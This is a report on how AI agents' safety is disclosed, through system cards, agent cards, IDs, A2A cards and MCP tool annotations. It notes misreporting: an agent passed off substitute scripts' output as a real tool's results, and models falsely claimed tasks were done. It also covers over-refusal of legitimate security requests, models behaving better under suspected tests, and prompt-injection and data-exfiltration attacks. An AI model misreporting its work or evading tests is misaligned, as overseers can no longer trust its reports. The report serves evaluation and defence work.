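To test Operator, OpenAI recruited outside testers in 20 countries and advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, so the testers sometimes built mock websites, databases and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledged that the testers' findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as a reason to release Operator to a limited group first.

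### What changed with ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) followed in July. It keeps the three sources of harm and lists safeguards for each. Unlike Operator, ChatGPT Agent had a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive, so a successful injection could do more harm. OpenAI therefore launched it with ChatGPT's memory switched off and restricted what the terminal could download. The card omits some safeguards and the details of specific attacks to avoid helping attackers.

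OpenAI compared the new agent with two versions of Operator, the original and a later one that used OpenAI's o3 model. Higher figures are better in every row below.

| What the agent should do | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation before a relevant action | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Ignore irrelevant instructions seen in the visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
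| Resist attempts to extract data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resist attempts to make it fetch private data and send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refuse high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 92% | 98% | 89% |

ChatGPT Agent did worse than the o3 version of Operator in four of the five rows, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the comparison. The gap in confirmations is small enough to be due to chance if the test was about as large as the one in January. OpenAI also thinks the 91.0% score is too low, because the test counted many correct pauses as failures. The drop in refusals of financial tasks, from 98% to 89%, is harder to dismiss.

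The weakest result, 67%, means the model gave in to a third of the attacks that tried to make it fetch private data. But OpenAI points out that these tests cover only the model's behaviour, not the rest of its defences. The Operator card reported how many attacks the monitor caught. The later card's section on prompt injection describes monitors and filters but gives no detection rate, so customers can't tell how well the complete product resists an attack.

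OpenAI improved its reporting on mistakes in one respect by giving separate confirmation rates for critical actions. The rates were 100% for financial transactions and for changes to who can open or edit a document, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These figures are much more informative than the overall rate, because missing 9% of confirmations is tolerable if nearly all the misses concern trivial actions. However, the card doesn't give the number of tasks behind them.

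The reporting got worse in another respect, as OpenAI included no test result for mistakes comparable to Operator's 13 errors in 100 errands. Staff did test the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of leaking sensitive data, and it passed all eight. That is weak evidence, because an agent that leaked data on one in five such tasks would still pass all eight about 17% of the time.

SecureBio, an outside group, tested the agent for biological risk. In one task, the agent couldn't install or run a protein-design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. A success rate would have counted this only as a failure, without showing that a user could have mistaken it for a success.

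SecureBio also had to test a product that was still changing. Partway through testing, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored lower than o3 on the affected questions. OpenAI reports this in the card, but some of the results may still describe a version that customers never used.

### Anthropic's cards put the model first

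Anthropic's cards are longer and organised around a model rather than one product. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 1, 2026, runs to more than 200 pages. Its chapter on agentic safety takes up about 13 pages, roughly half the length of the chapter on model welfare. One part of the agentic safety chapter covers malicious use of agents for coding, computer use and influence campaigns. The other covers prompt injection, with separate sections for coding, computer use and browser use.

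In OpenAI's terms, these two parts cover the user and the website. Anthropic puts most of its findings on the model's own misbehaviour, such as ignoring explicit constraints or falsely claiming to have finished a task, in the much longer alignment chapter. Success rates on office work, including AutomationBench, are in the capabilities chapter. An office manager would have to combine all three, and no heading in the contents matches Operator's list of everyday mistakes sorted by whether a user could reverse them.

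Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos, which it offers to vetted users. Anthropic states which version it used in each section, so readers can tell whether a result reflects the underlying model or what the public gets. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this arrangement for the next pair of models. Other developers could sensibly copy this practice, though these safeguards are aimed at weapons and hacking and would not stop an agent from making a purchasing mistake, such as ordering a ten-year supply of toner.

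Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, is equally explicit about what its agent tests leave out. The company tested the model in Claude Code and on computer-use tasks "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 was the most willing to help with security work that was harmless or had both good and bad uses, and it refused malicious requests least often. It resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every test that Anthropic reports, although the company also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

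Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported the opposite trade-off for Claude Sonnet 5. In cybersecurity tests with Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Operator had the same problem, and it seems likely to recur because a request to find a weakness in a program looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

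Testing without production safeguards is useful to a builder, whose harness may not include them. It is less useful to someone who uses Claude Code as Anthropic supplies it, because the results probably make the product look less safe than it is. Instructions alone can make a model behave more safely. Anthropic reports in its Opus 5 card that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. The toner agent's builder would use the API and would have to write its own instructions.

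Some of the best results come from Anthropic's own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios when the model acted as a browser agent. Attacks on Operator succeeded 23% of the time, though the two companies used different tests. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes about one time in 20. Real attackers would also look for whatever the tests had missed, and they can try repeatedly. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

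Buyers would find it hard to compare these figures with those of other developers. VentureBeat looked at what three companies had disclosed about prompt injection in somewhat older cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores, but it did not give attack success rates for each setting in which an agent works or show how those rates rise with repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over previous models without giving absolute rates, and its card for Gemini 3.8 Flash still does the same.

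Anthropic sometimes describes improvements in relative terms. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), it describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions". OpenAI's policy for Operator reflects the same concern with reversibility. Anthropic now tests for such actions in simulated scenarios, some of them modelled on real incidents. But readers can't use "much less likely" to estimate how many such actions to expect in a year of office work. A model may also behave better in a simulation than it would at work if it suspects that the scenario is simulated.

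### From test results to release decisions

System cards are most persuasive when a result has changed what the developer did. OpenAI's written threshold for biological risk is whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent met this threshold, but its models had been getting closer with each release. It therefore treated the agent as if it had met the threshold and activated the safeguards reserved for that level, a decision whose reasoning readers can follow and dispute.

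Anthropic also explains how its results affected its decisions. It ran most of the tests in-house, but outside evaluators tried different versions of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, including some without safety training. Their findings contributed to the decision to launch. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

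Even for catastrophic risks, the link between test results and a developer's decisions can be loose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most of the major system cards, complains that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then makes what amounts to a judgement call. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what higher score on the biological tests in the November 2026 card would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz still thinks most of these decisions turn out well, and agrees with this one, but objects to Anthropic's conclusion about how far the model speeds up AI research.

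OpenAI's Operator card sets no minimum confirmation rate for everyday actions, and the sections on mistakes and prompt injection in the ChatGPT Agent card set no thresholds either. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent although it resisted some attacks less well than the previous version of Operator. That may have been the right decision, given the monitors and other safeguards around the model. But nobody outside the company can check, because OpenAI published neither the standard the product had to meet nor the results for the complete product.

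A threshold would also need a stable test. OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges between system cards, and models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. The change was reasonable because some of the old tasks had become trivial, and OpenAI ran two earlier models on the new set so readers could compare results. Developers will have to keep replacing tests as agents improve. A buyer can follow progress across several cards only if the developer repeats the old test or retests the old model each time.

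A longer card wouldn't necessarily help. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" next to the "giant doorstops" that Anthropic publishes. An expert reviewer can make good use of a long card. But an ordinary buyer can learn more about the chance of a wrong order from Operator's 17-page card than they would expect from a 200-page one, because OpenAI ran 100 plausible errands and listed what went wrong.

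### Agents that work while the user is away

Most of Operator's protection against mistakes depended on a person at the screen. That person had to read each confirmation, and in watch mode the agent stopped if they left the page. Newer products are meant to run without this supervision. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026) describes Dots as "always-on agents". Each has its own computer and works across the apps the customer connects. They can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

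On the day of the launch, OpenAI also published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a page for customers about the product's protections. It covers a protected workspace for each agent, secure sign-ins, "Custom Rules" that let customers set their preferences, and a separate check before an agent acts. The check is a reasonable substitute for some of the attention that Operator expected from its user, since it can work while the user is asleep.

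To judge the check as they could judge Operator's confirmations, customers would need to know what share of risky actions it lets through and what share of harmless ones it blocks. Customers define what their agents may do on their own, so one figure for each share wouldn't be enough. If an office's rules let an agent spend up to $100 without asking, nobody sees a confirmation for a $90 order, and the 90% reduction that OpenAI reported for Operator doesn't apply to that order. OpenAI could test a few typical sets of rules and publish the results for each, but only the office knows which rules it has chosen.

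## A standard card for every deployed agent

An office manager choosing between OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and an agent built with HubSpot's Breeze would find a detailed system card for the first and mostly compliance certificates for the second. The manager could not compare the two products from these documents. Like HubSpot, most companies that sell agents build on a model that another company trained, so better system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to describe most agents on the market.

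Supporters of a standard agent card want all these companies to answer the same questions about each agent, whoever trained the model. Customers buy the whole agent, so it makes sense to document all of it. Omissions are also easier to spot in a short, fixed list of questions than in a 200-page system card, where a reader may not notice that a topic is missing.

### How researchers fill in the AI Agent Index

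Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, introduced an agent card because they could find no equivalent of the model card for agents. It is unrelated to the A2A Agent Card, a file that other software reads. They completed a card for each of 67 systems that developers had released or announced by the end of 2024. Developers write their own model cards and system cards, but these outside researchers drafted the agent cards from public information. They then asked each developer for corrections, and 36% replied.

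The 2024 card had 33 fields in six categories: basic information, the developer, system components, guardrails and oversight, evaluations, and ecosystem. Many fields came with a question, such as "What direct actions can the system take?" The card had no separate field for the agent's autonomy level, the actions that need a user's approval, or past incidents.

The 2025 card has all three. Staufer and colleagues covered fewer agents in more depth and changed most of the form. According to the AI Agent Index, they kept only nine of the old fields unchanged, reworked others into 16 fields, added 16 new ones and deleted eight. The resulting 41 fields are again in six categories. Four more fields record why the agent qualified for the index, such as how often people search for it, for a total of 45.

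The table shows one field from each category, with shortened entries from two of the AI Agent Index's completed cards, *ChatGPT Agent* and *Copilot Agents*. Copilot Agents are agents that businesses build for themselves with Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

| Category (number of fields) | Sample field | ChatGPT Agent | Copilot Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overview (8) | Advertised use | Complex tasks from start to finish | Expense reports, customer records, IT tickets, supplier communications |
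| Company and accountability (8) | Safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard |
| Technical capabilities (8) | What the agent can act on | A browser, and a terminal with limited network access | Microsoft 365 apps |
| Autonomy and control (5) | Autonomy level | L2–L4 | L1–L2 while someone designs an agent, L2–L4 once it runs |
| Ecosystem interaction (4) | How websites can identify the agent | A cryptographic signature on every request | Depends on how the customer configures it |
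| Safety, evaluation and impact (8) | Sandboxing (isolation from other systems) | A virtual computer that OpenAI hosts | None found |

Seven of the researchers divided up the fields, so the same person judged a given field for all 30 products. A second person reviewed each of the 1,350 entries, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They used product documentation, demos and company policies, but ran no tests of their own. The entries average 14 words. The paper passed peer review, and Staufer and colleagues presented it at a conference on fairness and accountability in June 2026.

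Dividing the work by field should make products easier to compare, but it may also leave contradictions on a card. One entry on ChatGPT Agent's card lists access to past chats and stored memories, while another lists a safeguard that turned memory off at launch. Both could be true if OpenAI switched memory on later, but a reader can't tell from the card whether it did.

The researchers also tried to record only tests of the agent itself, so that readers wouldn't mistake the underlying model's good score for a test of the product. This rule is right but hard to apply. For example, Claude Code's entry on internal safety tests refers readers to the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5.

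### "None" and "none found"

In the 2024 cards, Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" wherever they had no information. A reader who saw "None" under safety tests couldn't tell whether the developer had run no tests or had published nothing about them. Staufer and colleagues separated these cases in the 2025 cards, where "None" means they confirmed that something was absent and "None found" means they found no public information about it. "Not applicable" covers questions that don't arise, such as the parent company of an independent firm.

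The Copilot Agents card has "None found" for both guardrails and sandboxing, but this doesn't mean that Microsoft has neither. The same card lists attacks by Microsoft's own testers and penetration tests by outside firms, both on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An office manager should probably ask the supplier about any "None found" entry, and restrict what the agent can reach if the entry is "None".

The incidents field is harder to interpret. The ChatGPT Agent card has "None found" under known incidents, which could mean that no incident occurred, that nobody noticed one, or that nobody published it. This is weak evidence of safety for a famous product that many security researchers attack, and hardly any evidence for an obscure one.

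### A card with a history of hazards

Staufer and colleagues describe each agent as it stood on December 31, 2025, and a builder may have replaced an agent's model several times since. In "Blueprints of Trust", Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a Hazard-Aware System Card that changes with the product.

The card's essential parts are a description of the system, a log of possible hazards with the safeguards against each, and a list of the problems that the current version fixes. Each hazard gets a number, such as ASH-2025-0142, where ASH stands for "AI Safety Hazard". The numbering is modeled on the CVE system, which gives known software vulnerabilities public numbers so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

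Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imaginary health chatbot. Its users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company gives the hazard a number, strengthens a safety check, and tells the chatbot to refer such questions to a doctor. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the date, the hazard and the components it changed. A buyer could read a few years of such entries to learn how quickly the company fixes problems. The number of entries would be a poor guide to safety, because a careful company may find and report more hazards than a careless one.

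The proposal fits agents less well than its other features suggest, because the card's section on agentic architecture is optional, even though that is what an agent's buyer most needs to know about. There is also no central body to issue hazard numbers. Companies would assign their own, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede could lead to overlapping numbers and confusion.

They have better answers to two practical worries. A company would avoid helping attackers by publishing the general hazard but keeping the exact method of attack private. Software would spare engineers constant paperwork by generating the card from records the company already creates when building the product. Red Hat's team has published proof-of-concept code for this, but the paper includes no trial on a deployed agent.

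### What practitioners want on a card

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* is by Yomna Elsayed and Cecily Jones of Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. They interviewed ten practitioners and experts at companies that were expanding their use of agents, and surveyed 370 executives.

Nearly all the interviewees wanted an inventory of agents before anything else. "You have to start with a catalog, because the rest is very complex," one explained. Employees with no technical background can now create agents, and some companies have thousands, so a company may not know about every agent that needs a card.

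The interviewees' strongest reason for wanting cards as well as an inventory was that agents often run with their creator's access. Suppose a hospital employee who is allowed to see patient records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. An inventory would list the agent and its owner but wouldn't reveal this problem. A card would, because its evidence of least privilege would have to show which records the agent can open and why it needs them.

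The paper's survey results concern oversight more generally. For example, 80.2% of the executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical. The support for cards therefore comes mainly from ten interviews. Elsayed and Jones designed a preliminary card for a security-monitoring agent, but they report no trial of it. They suggest that governance software should fill in cards directly from the platforms agents run on. Credo AI has a commercial interest in this approach, though it's hard to see how a company could keep thousands of cards current by hand.

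### A formal vocabulary for health care

*AGENT-O* (Li and Tao, 2026) presents a more formal framework, developed at the Mayo Clinic. It is an ontology, a vocabulary with precise relations between its terms, so software can check whether a card follows the rules and search many cards at once. Its 252 classes cover such things as tools, risks and human reviews.

AGENT-O prevents some common confusions by separating a model's role in the agent, the version of the model, and the particular deployment that ran. On a card for the toner agent, the role might be choosing a cartridge, and the version might be Gemini 3.8 Flash. The deployment would be the service the builder connected to on a given date, with given settings. If two offices got different results from the same version, the deployment records could help explain why.

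Li and Tao drew the vocabulary from surveys of AI agents and from existing standards for health data, software and risk management. They checked that 12 searches of example records returned the right answers, and that the vocabulary could represent two published medical systems and a benchmark. They also had GPT-5.1 score 279 papers on how completely they described an agent or related work. Each paper's score is

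C = 100 × Σ(*w* × *s*) / Σ*w*

where *w* is the weight of a topic and *s* is 1 if the paper covers it, 0.5 if it covers it partly and 0 if it doesn't. Architecture and evaluation each have a weight of 25%, provenance and governance 20% each, and benchmark procedures 10%.

The median score was 67.5, which is what a paper gets if it covers evaluation and benchmark procedures fully and the other three topics partly. Among papers to which each topic applied, about 74% fully covered evaluation, but only 17% fully covered governance and safety, which includes who can review or override the agent. The scores are estimates, since Li and Tao did not have several people check the model's judgements. They concern research papers, not products on sale, and a complete description doesn't mean that an agent is safe.

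### The four cards compared

| What a reader wants to know | AI Agent Index, 2025 | "Blueprints of Trust" | Practitioners' card | AGENT-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Developer, legal entity, parent company | Governance contacts | Owner or deployer, and developer | Accountability |
| What can it reach and do? | Inputs, tools and actions | System diagram and data flows, with the agentic architecture optional | Connected tools and agents, direct abilities | Tools, workflow steps, proposed actions |
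| What limits it? | Approvals, stop controls, guardrails | Safeguards against each hazard | Evidence of least privilege | Data permissions, human review, overrides |
| How autonomous is it? | L1–L5 | No dedicated field | Task-level, semi-autonomous or fully autonomous | Automation |
| What has gone wrong? | Incidents in 2025 | Numbered hazards, with fixes for each version | No dedicated field | Incidents and test failures |
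| Who fills it in? | Outside researchers | The vendor, mostly by software | The company using the agent, ideally by software | Authors or curators |
| How far has anyone tried it? | 30 agents, after 67 with the 2024 card | Sample code and an imaginary case | One preliminary prototype | Three cases and 279 papers |

The Index's card has been used by far the most. That use shows that researchers can fill in the fields, but not whether a card helps buyers choose better. The other proposals include things an office would want that the Index lacks, particularly a named owner inside the company, proof of restricted access and a record of fixes.

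### A card for the toner agent

A short card for the imaginary toner agent can combine these features. The entries below are as invented as the agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The office manager, who can switch the agent off |
| Builder and model | The software firm, harness version 2.1, running Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Purpose | Reordering printer supplies when staff ask for them |
| Autonomy | L5 for reversible actions, L4 for irreversible ones |
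| Tests of the model | Google's model card |
| Tests of the whole agent | None. The builder confirms that it ran none. |
| Outside security tests | None found. The builder has not replied. |
| Problems fixed | Version 2.0 paid twice after a checkout timed out. Version 2.1 looks for an order confirmation before it tries again. |
| Contact for shops | An address that the agent includes with every order |
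| Valid until | The model, a tool or a spending limit changes |

A second table covers what the agent can do.

| Action | Type | Limit, and what enforces it | Does the agent ask first? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read requests for supplies | Read-only | One shared mailbox (mail system) | No | Nothing to undo |
| Compare prices online | Read-only | No saved passwords (browser settings) | No | Nothing to undo |
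| Add a purchase to the ledger | Reversible | Can't edit or delete entries (ledger software) | No | The bookkeeper corrects it |
| Order from an approved shop | Reversible | $100 an order, $500 a month (bank) | No | Return the goods within 30 days |
| Place any other order | Irreversible | Payment blocked until approval (bank) | Yes | Perhaps a refund, but nobody can count on it |
| Email a supplier | Irreversible | Sending blocked until approval (harness) | Yes | Send a correction |

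The third column matters because a limit's reliability depends on what enforces it. If the $100 limit were just a line in the agent's instructions, the model could misread it, or a prompt injection could override it. A limit set at the bank holds whatever the model does. The monthly cap is there because a limit on each order wouldn't stop the agent from placing 50 orders of $90.

Payments appear in two rows because a payment to an approved shop can be easy to reverse through a return, while a payment to a fake shop can be impossible to recover. Read-only actions also carry risk, because the agent would encounter a prompt injection by reading mail or web pages. The rows further down list the damage that could follow.

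### One grade for many actions

The autonomy level is the least informative field on many of the Index's cards. Claude Code's entry is L1–L4, which covers most of the scale, because the level depends on whether the user has it draft a plan or lets it approve its own steps. A buyer can learn little from such a wide range about whether the agent will delete a file without asking.

Autonomy labels can also mislead. Lassiter and Bent describe two scales, and a "collaborator" is level 2 on one and level 3 on the other, so a card should at least name the scale it uses. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* traces the grading of machines by autonomy to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, which later researchers refined to distinguish types of automation as well as levels.

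Defenders of the grade can reply that it was always meant to be read alongside other information. The Index has separate fields for approvals, monitoring and stopping the agent, and a list of actions like the toner agent's adds the missing detail. A grade can still help a company with thousands of agents decide which to inspect first. The most useful grade for this would be the highest level at which an agent can do something irreversible. The toner agent would get L4, even though it buys most of its cartridges without asking anyone.

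### Agents that every customer sets up differently

A customisable agent has too many versions to document individually. If a platform offers ten tools, and a customer can leave each one off, make it read-only or give it write access, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, not counting changes to the agent's instructions.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues put all of a system's configurations under one entry. Staufer and colleagues chose the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up, and noted the default settings. Their choice gives a reasonable upper limit on what an agent might do, but it can make a cautious customer's agent look riskier than it is. Breeze, for instance, requires approval by default, but its card has to cover agents that run without approval.

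A better solution is to split the card between the platform's builder and the customers who build agents on it. Microsoft already publishes separate "platform cards" and "application cards", and replaced its Transparency Note for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an application card in February 2026. Microsoft's *Responsible AI overview* directs readers to a platform card covering all of Copilot Studio and to separate answers about individual features. Customers could add a short card for each agent they build.

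The customer then has to describe only the combinations it uses, which for the toner agent is one out of thousands. Software could fill in the tools and permissions, leaving a person to supply the purpose, the owner and how to undo each action. But splitting the card doesn't produce new tests, and the customer may not know how to run its own.

### What outsiders can't see

Researchers who rely on public information will miss whatever a company keeps private. Microsoft commissions outside penetration tests of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the public page that the Index's researchers used doesn't include the findings. Asking the companies helped only a little. For the 2025 cards, 23% responded in some way, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. Staufer and colleagues think the response rate was higher the year before because that index included more academic groups, which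 tended to reply.

A card written by outsiders is still worth having, because they aren't selling the product and because readers can compare one company's blank fields with a competitor's answers. A company filling in its own card knows far more, but it can choose what to emphasise. Casper and colleagues gave no scores, partly because they worried that developers might game an index by disclosing just enough to fill the boxes.

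For most agents, though, no outsider will write a card. The 2025 Index covers only general-purpose products that are open to the public and either attract a lot of interest or come from a major developer. The toner agent would meet none of these criteria. Its card would have to come from the builder and the office, and a careless office could copy the builder's brochure into it.

But the office can check the most important entries without anyone's cooperation. The manager can log in as the agent and try to place a $101 order, open a colleague's mailbox and delete a line from the ledger. If any attempt succeeds, the card is wrong.

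## Agent descriptions that other software reads

The office manager can spend a morning checking the toner agent's card, but the shops that the agent visits can't. A shop's website has to decide within milliseconds whether to send a page, block the visitor or limit how often it can come back. A payment service has only slightly longer to approve a charge. Other agents also have to decide quickly, for instance when choosing between several agents that offer to do the same job. Nobody can read a document in that time, so disclosure can affect these decisions only as structured data that accompanies the agent or that software can look up.

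Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, made an early case for such data. People and businesses that deal with an AI system often can't find out which system it is or whom to contact if it misbehaves. Other industries use identifiers for this. An aircraft's tail number links it to its maintenance and incident history, and a serial number lets a manufacturer recall a faulty appliance.

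### An ID for each running agent

The proposed ID consists of a unique string, called the identifier, and any useful facts attached to it, called attributes. Attributes might include the deployer's name, a system card or a list of past incidents. The identifier refers to an "instance", roughly one user's session with one system. Chan and colleagues chose this level of detail because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently, for example if prompt injection has affected only one of them.

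Chan and colleagues suggest joining a code for the system to a code for the instance. The toner agent's identifier might be "toner-agent-2.1:office-0417". The part before the colon would have to change if the builder replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash, since they treat a new underlying model as a new system. A shop could then notice the replacement, which it currently cannot do.

In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can already block the agent's access token or internet address, but the agent can move on to other forums, and the forums have no shared way to identify it. With an ID, they could all report the same agent to its deployer, who could shut it down. IDs would help less in another scenario, an investigation of scam calls. Chan and colleagues concede that investigators could trace the callers' internet addresses without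 IDs, so IDs might only save time.

IDs also create risks. Records of an agent's activity could identify its user, and a stolen ID could implicate an innocent person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. They would let agents without an ID keep using services, perhaps with restrictions. This seems a sensible balance, because a toner shop, for example, risks little by showing its prices to an agent without an ID.

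Several formats cover parts of such an ID, and each has a different reader.

| Format | What it contains | Who reads it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A Agent Card | An agent's skills, address and login methods | An agent that wants to hand over a job | Who published the card, if it has a signature |
| MCP tool annotations | Whether a tool only reads, or can change or destroy something | The harness, before the agent uses the tool | Nothing |
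| HTTP Message Signatures | A signature on a web request | The website that receives the request | Which service's key signed the request |
| AgentFacts | Claims about an agent, including outside evaluations | Anyone deciding whether to deal with the agent | Who signed each claim, and whether they have withdrawn it |
| Policy Card | What an agent may do and what evidence it must keep | The agent's own harness, and auditors | Nothing, unless something enforces the rules |

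### What an A2A Agent Card declares

The term "agent card" has several meanings. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses it for the information attached to an agent's identifier, while Casper and colleagues use it for a form that people read. Google released the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 so that an agent could hand a job to one built by another company. An A2A Agent Card is a small file that advertises an agent to other agents. The provider puts it at a fixed address on its website so that other agents can find it. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), dates the final text of version 1.0 to March 12, 2026.

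Suppose the toner agent accepts jobs in this way, and a second agent, which monitors the office's printers, needs to send it one. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields on a card, eight of them required. The table below follows the definitions in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, and its right-hand column is a short card for the toner agent.

| Field | What it contains | The toner agent's entry |
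|---|---|---|
| name (required) | A name that people can read | Toner Agent |
| description (required) | The agent's purpose | Reorders printer supplies for one office |
| supportedInterfaces (required) | Addresses that accept requests, in order of preference | One address on the builder's server, using A2A 1.0 |
| version (required) | The version of the agent | 2.1 |
| capabilities (required) | Optional protocol features that the agent supports | Live progress updates |
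| defaultInputModes (required) | Types of data it accepts | Plain text |
| defaultOutputModes (required) | Types of data it returns | Plain text |
| skills (required) | Each skill's ID, name, description and keywords | "Reorder toner": buys the right cartridge for a named printer |
| provider | The organisation behind the agent, and its website | The software firm |
| documentationUrl | A link to further documentation | The builder's manual |
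| securitySchemes | Ways for a caller to prove its identity | The office's login system |
| securityRequirements | Which of those a caller must use | The office's login system |
| signatures | Digital signatures on the card | One, made with the builder's key |
| iconUrl | A link to an icon | A picture of a cartridge |

The two security fields protect the toner agent from strangers who might try to give it orders, but they don't protect shops or colleagues from the toner agent. The printer-monitoring agent can learn from this card how to send a job, but the card has no fields for most safety questions.

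| Safety question | Answer on the card |
|---|---|
| Which model and tools does the agent use? | Unanswered. The version number covers the agent as a whole. |
| How much can it spend, and where? | Unanswered |
| Does it ask a person before it pays? | Unanswered |
| Can anyone undo an order? | Unanswered |
| Has anyone tested it, or found faults in it? | Unanswered, unless the linked manual covers this |
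| Who can switch it off? | Unanswered. The card names the builder, but the office manager has the switch. |

These omissions are partly deliberate. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so a caller gets no information about its tools, memory or model. Companies may have good reasons to keep such details private. A caller may not need them to request a driving route, but it probably does before it gives the agent a budget to spend.

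Anyone can add to the format by defining an extension, a block of extra information that a provider lists under "capabilities". The provider can also mark an extension as required, so callers must understand and comply with it. Payment companies could agree on an extension for spending limits, for example, but it would be of little use until many agents could read it. Providers can also give a fuller card to callers who have logged in, which would be a better place for details that might help an attacker.

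Much of the card is ordinary prose inside a structured file. As Ghumare notes, A2A gives skills no defined meaning beyond their names, keywords and examples, so a language model often has to judge whether a skill fits the job. This weakens the argument that structured data allows a decision in milliseconds. The text can also mislead the agent that reads it. Two annotators working with Guirao Aguilera and colleagues judged 28 of 310 public cards suspicious or malicious.

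A separate model can screen cards first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the most accurate of nine models in the same study, caught 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 harmless cards. In tests on other cards, it took about 4.5 seconds per card. A caller could reuse the result but would need to screen the card again after every change.

### Labels on an agent's tools

Before the toner agent uses a tool, its harness can check the tool's labels. MCP introduced these labels, or annotations, in March 2025. As the maintainers of Model Context Protocol (2026) explain, a tool's supplier can answer four yes-or-no questions:

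- Is the tool read-only? If the supplier doesn't answer, the default is no.
- Is it destructive, meaning that it may do more than add things? The default is yes.
- Is it idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call is safe? The default is no.
- Is it open-world, meaning that it deals with outside systems such as the web? The default is yes.

The defaults are cautious, so a harness should treat an unlabelled tool as if it might delete something. If tools have good labels, the harness could let the agent compare prices freely but show a warning before the agent deletes a file.

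A label proves nothing about the tool, however. When the idea first came up for review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how software could use a flag it couldn't trust. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are therefore most useful inside one organisation. The office can rely on labels from ledger software it runs, but it can learn very little from the same labels if they come from an unknown shop.

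Even an honest label can mislead. Ordering toner adds an order and deletes nothing, so a supplier could reasonably label its ordering tool non-destructive. A harness that relied on the label might then let the agent pay without asking for approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts moving money as destructive, but suppliers don't have to use that definition.

The labels are also too simple to prevent some common failures. Version 2.0 of the toner agent paid twice after a checkout timed out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes the same sequence with an invoice, in which the payment goes through, the confirmation never arrives, and the agent tries again. The idempotent label indicates whether a repeat is safe, but it doesn't provide an order number that would let the shop recognise the repeat, or a way to check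 whether the first payment succeeded. Trofimov and Novikov identify eight kinds of failure involving outside effects, and find that MCP's annotations can't fully express what is needed to prevent any of them.

A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. Searching a mailbox is fairly safe by itself, but much riskier if the agent can also read web pages and email strangers. By March 2026, developers had made five proposals for new annotations or related features, some of which would help software spot such combinations. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers still advise developers to rely on firm controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

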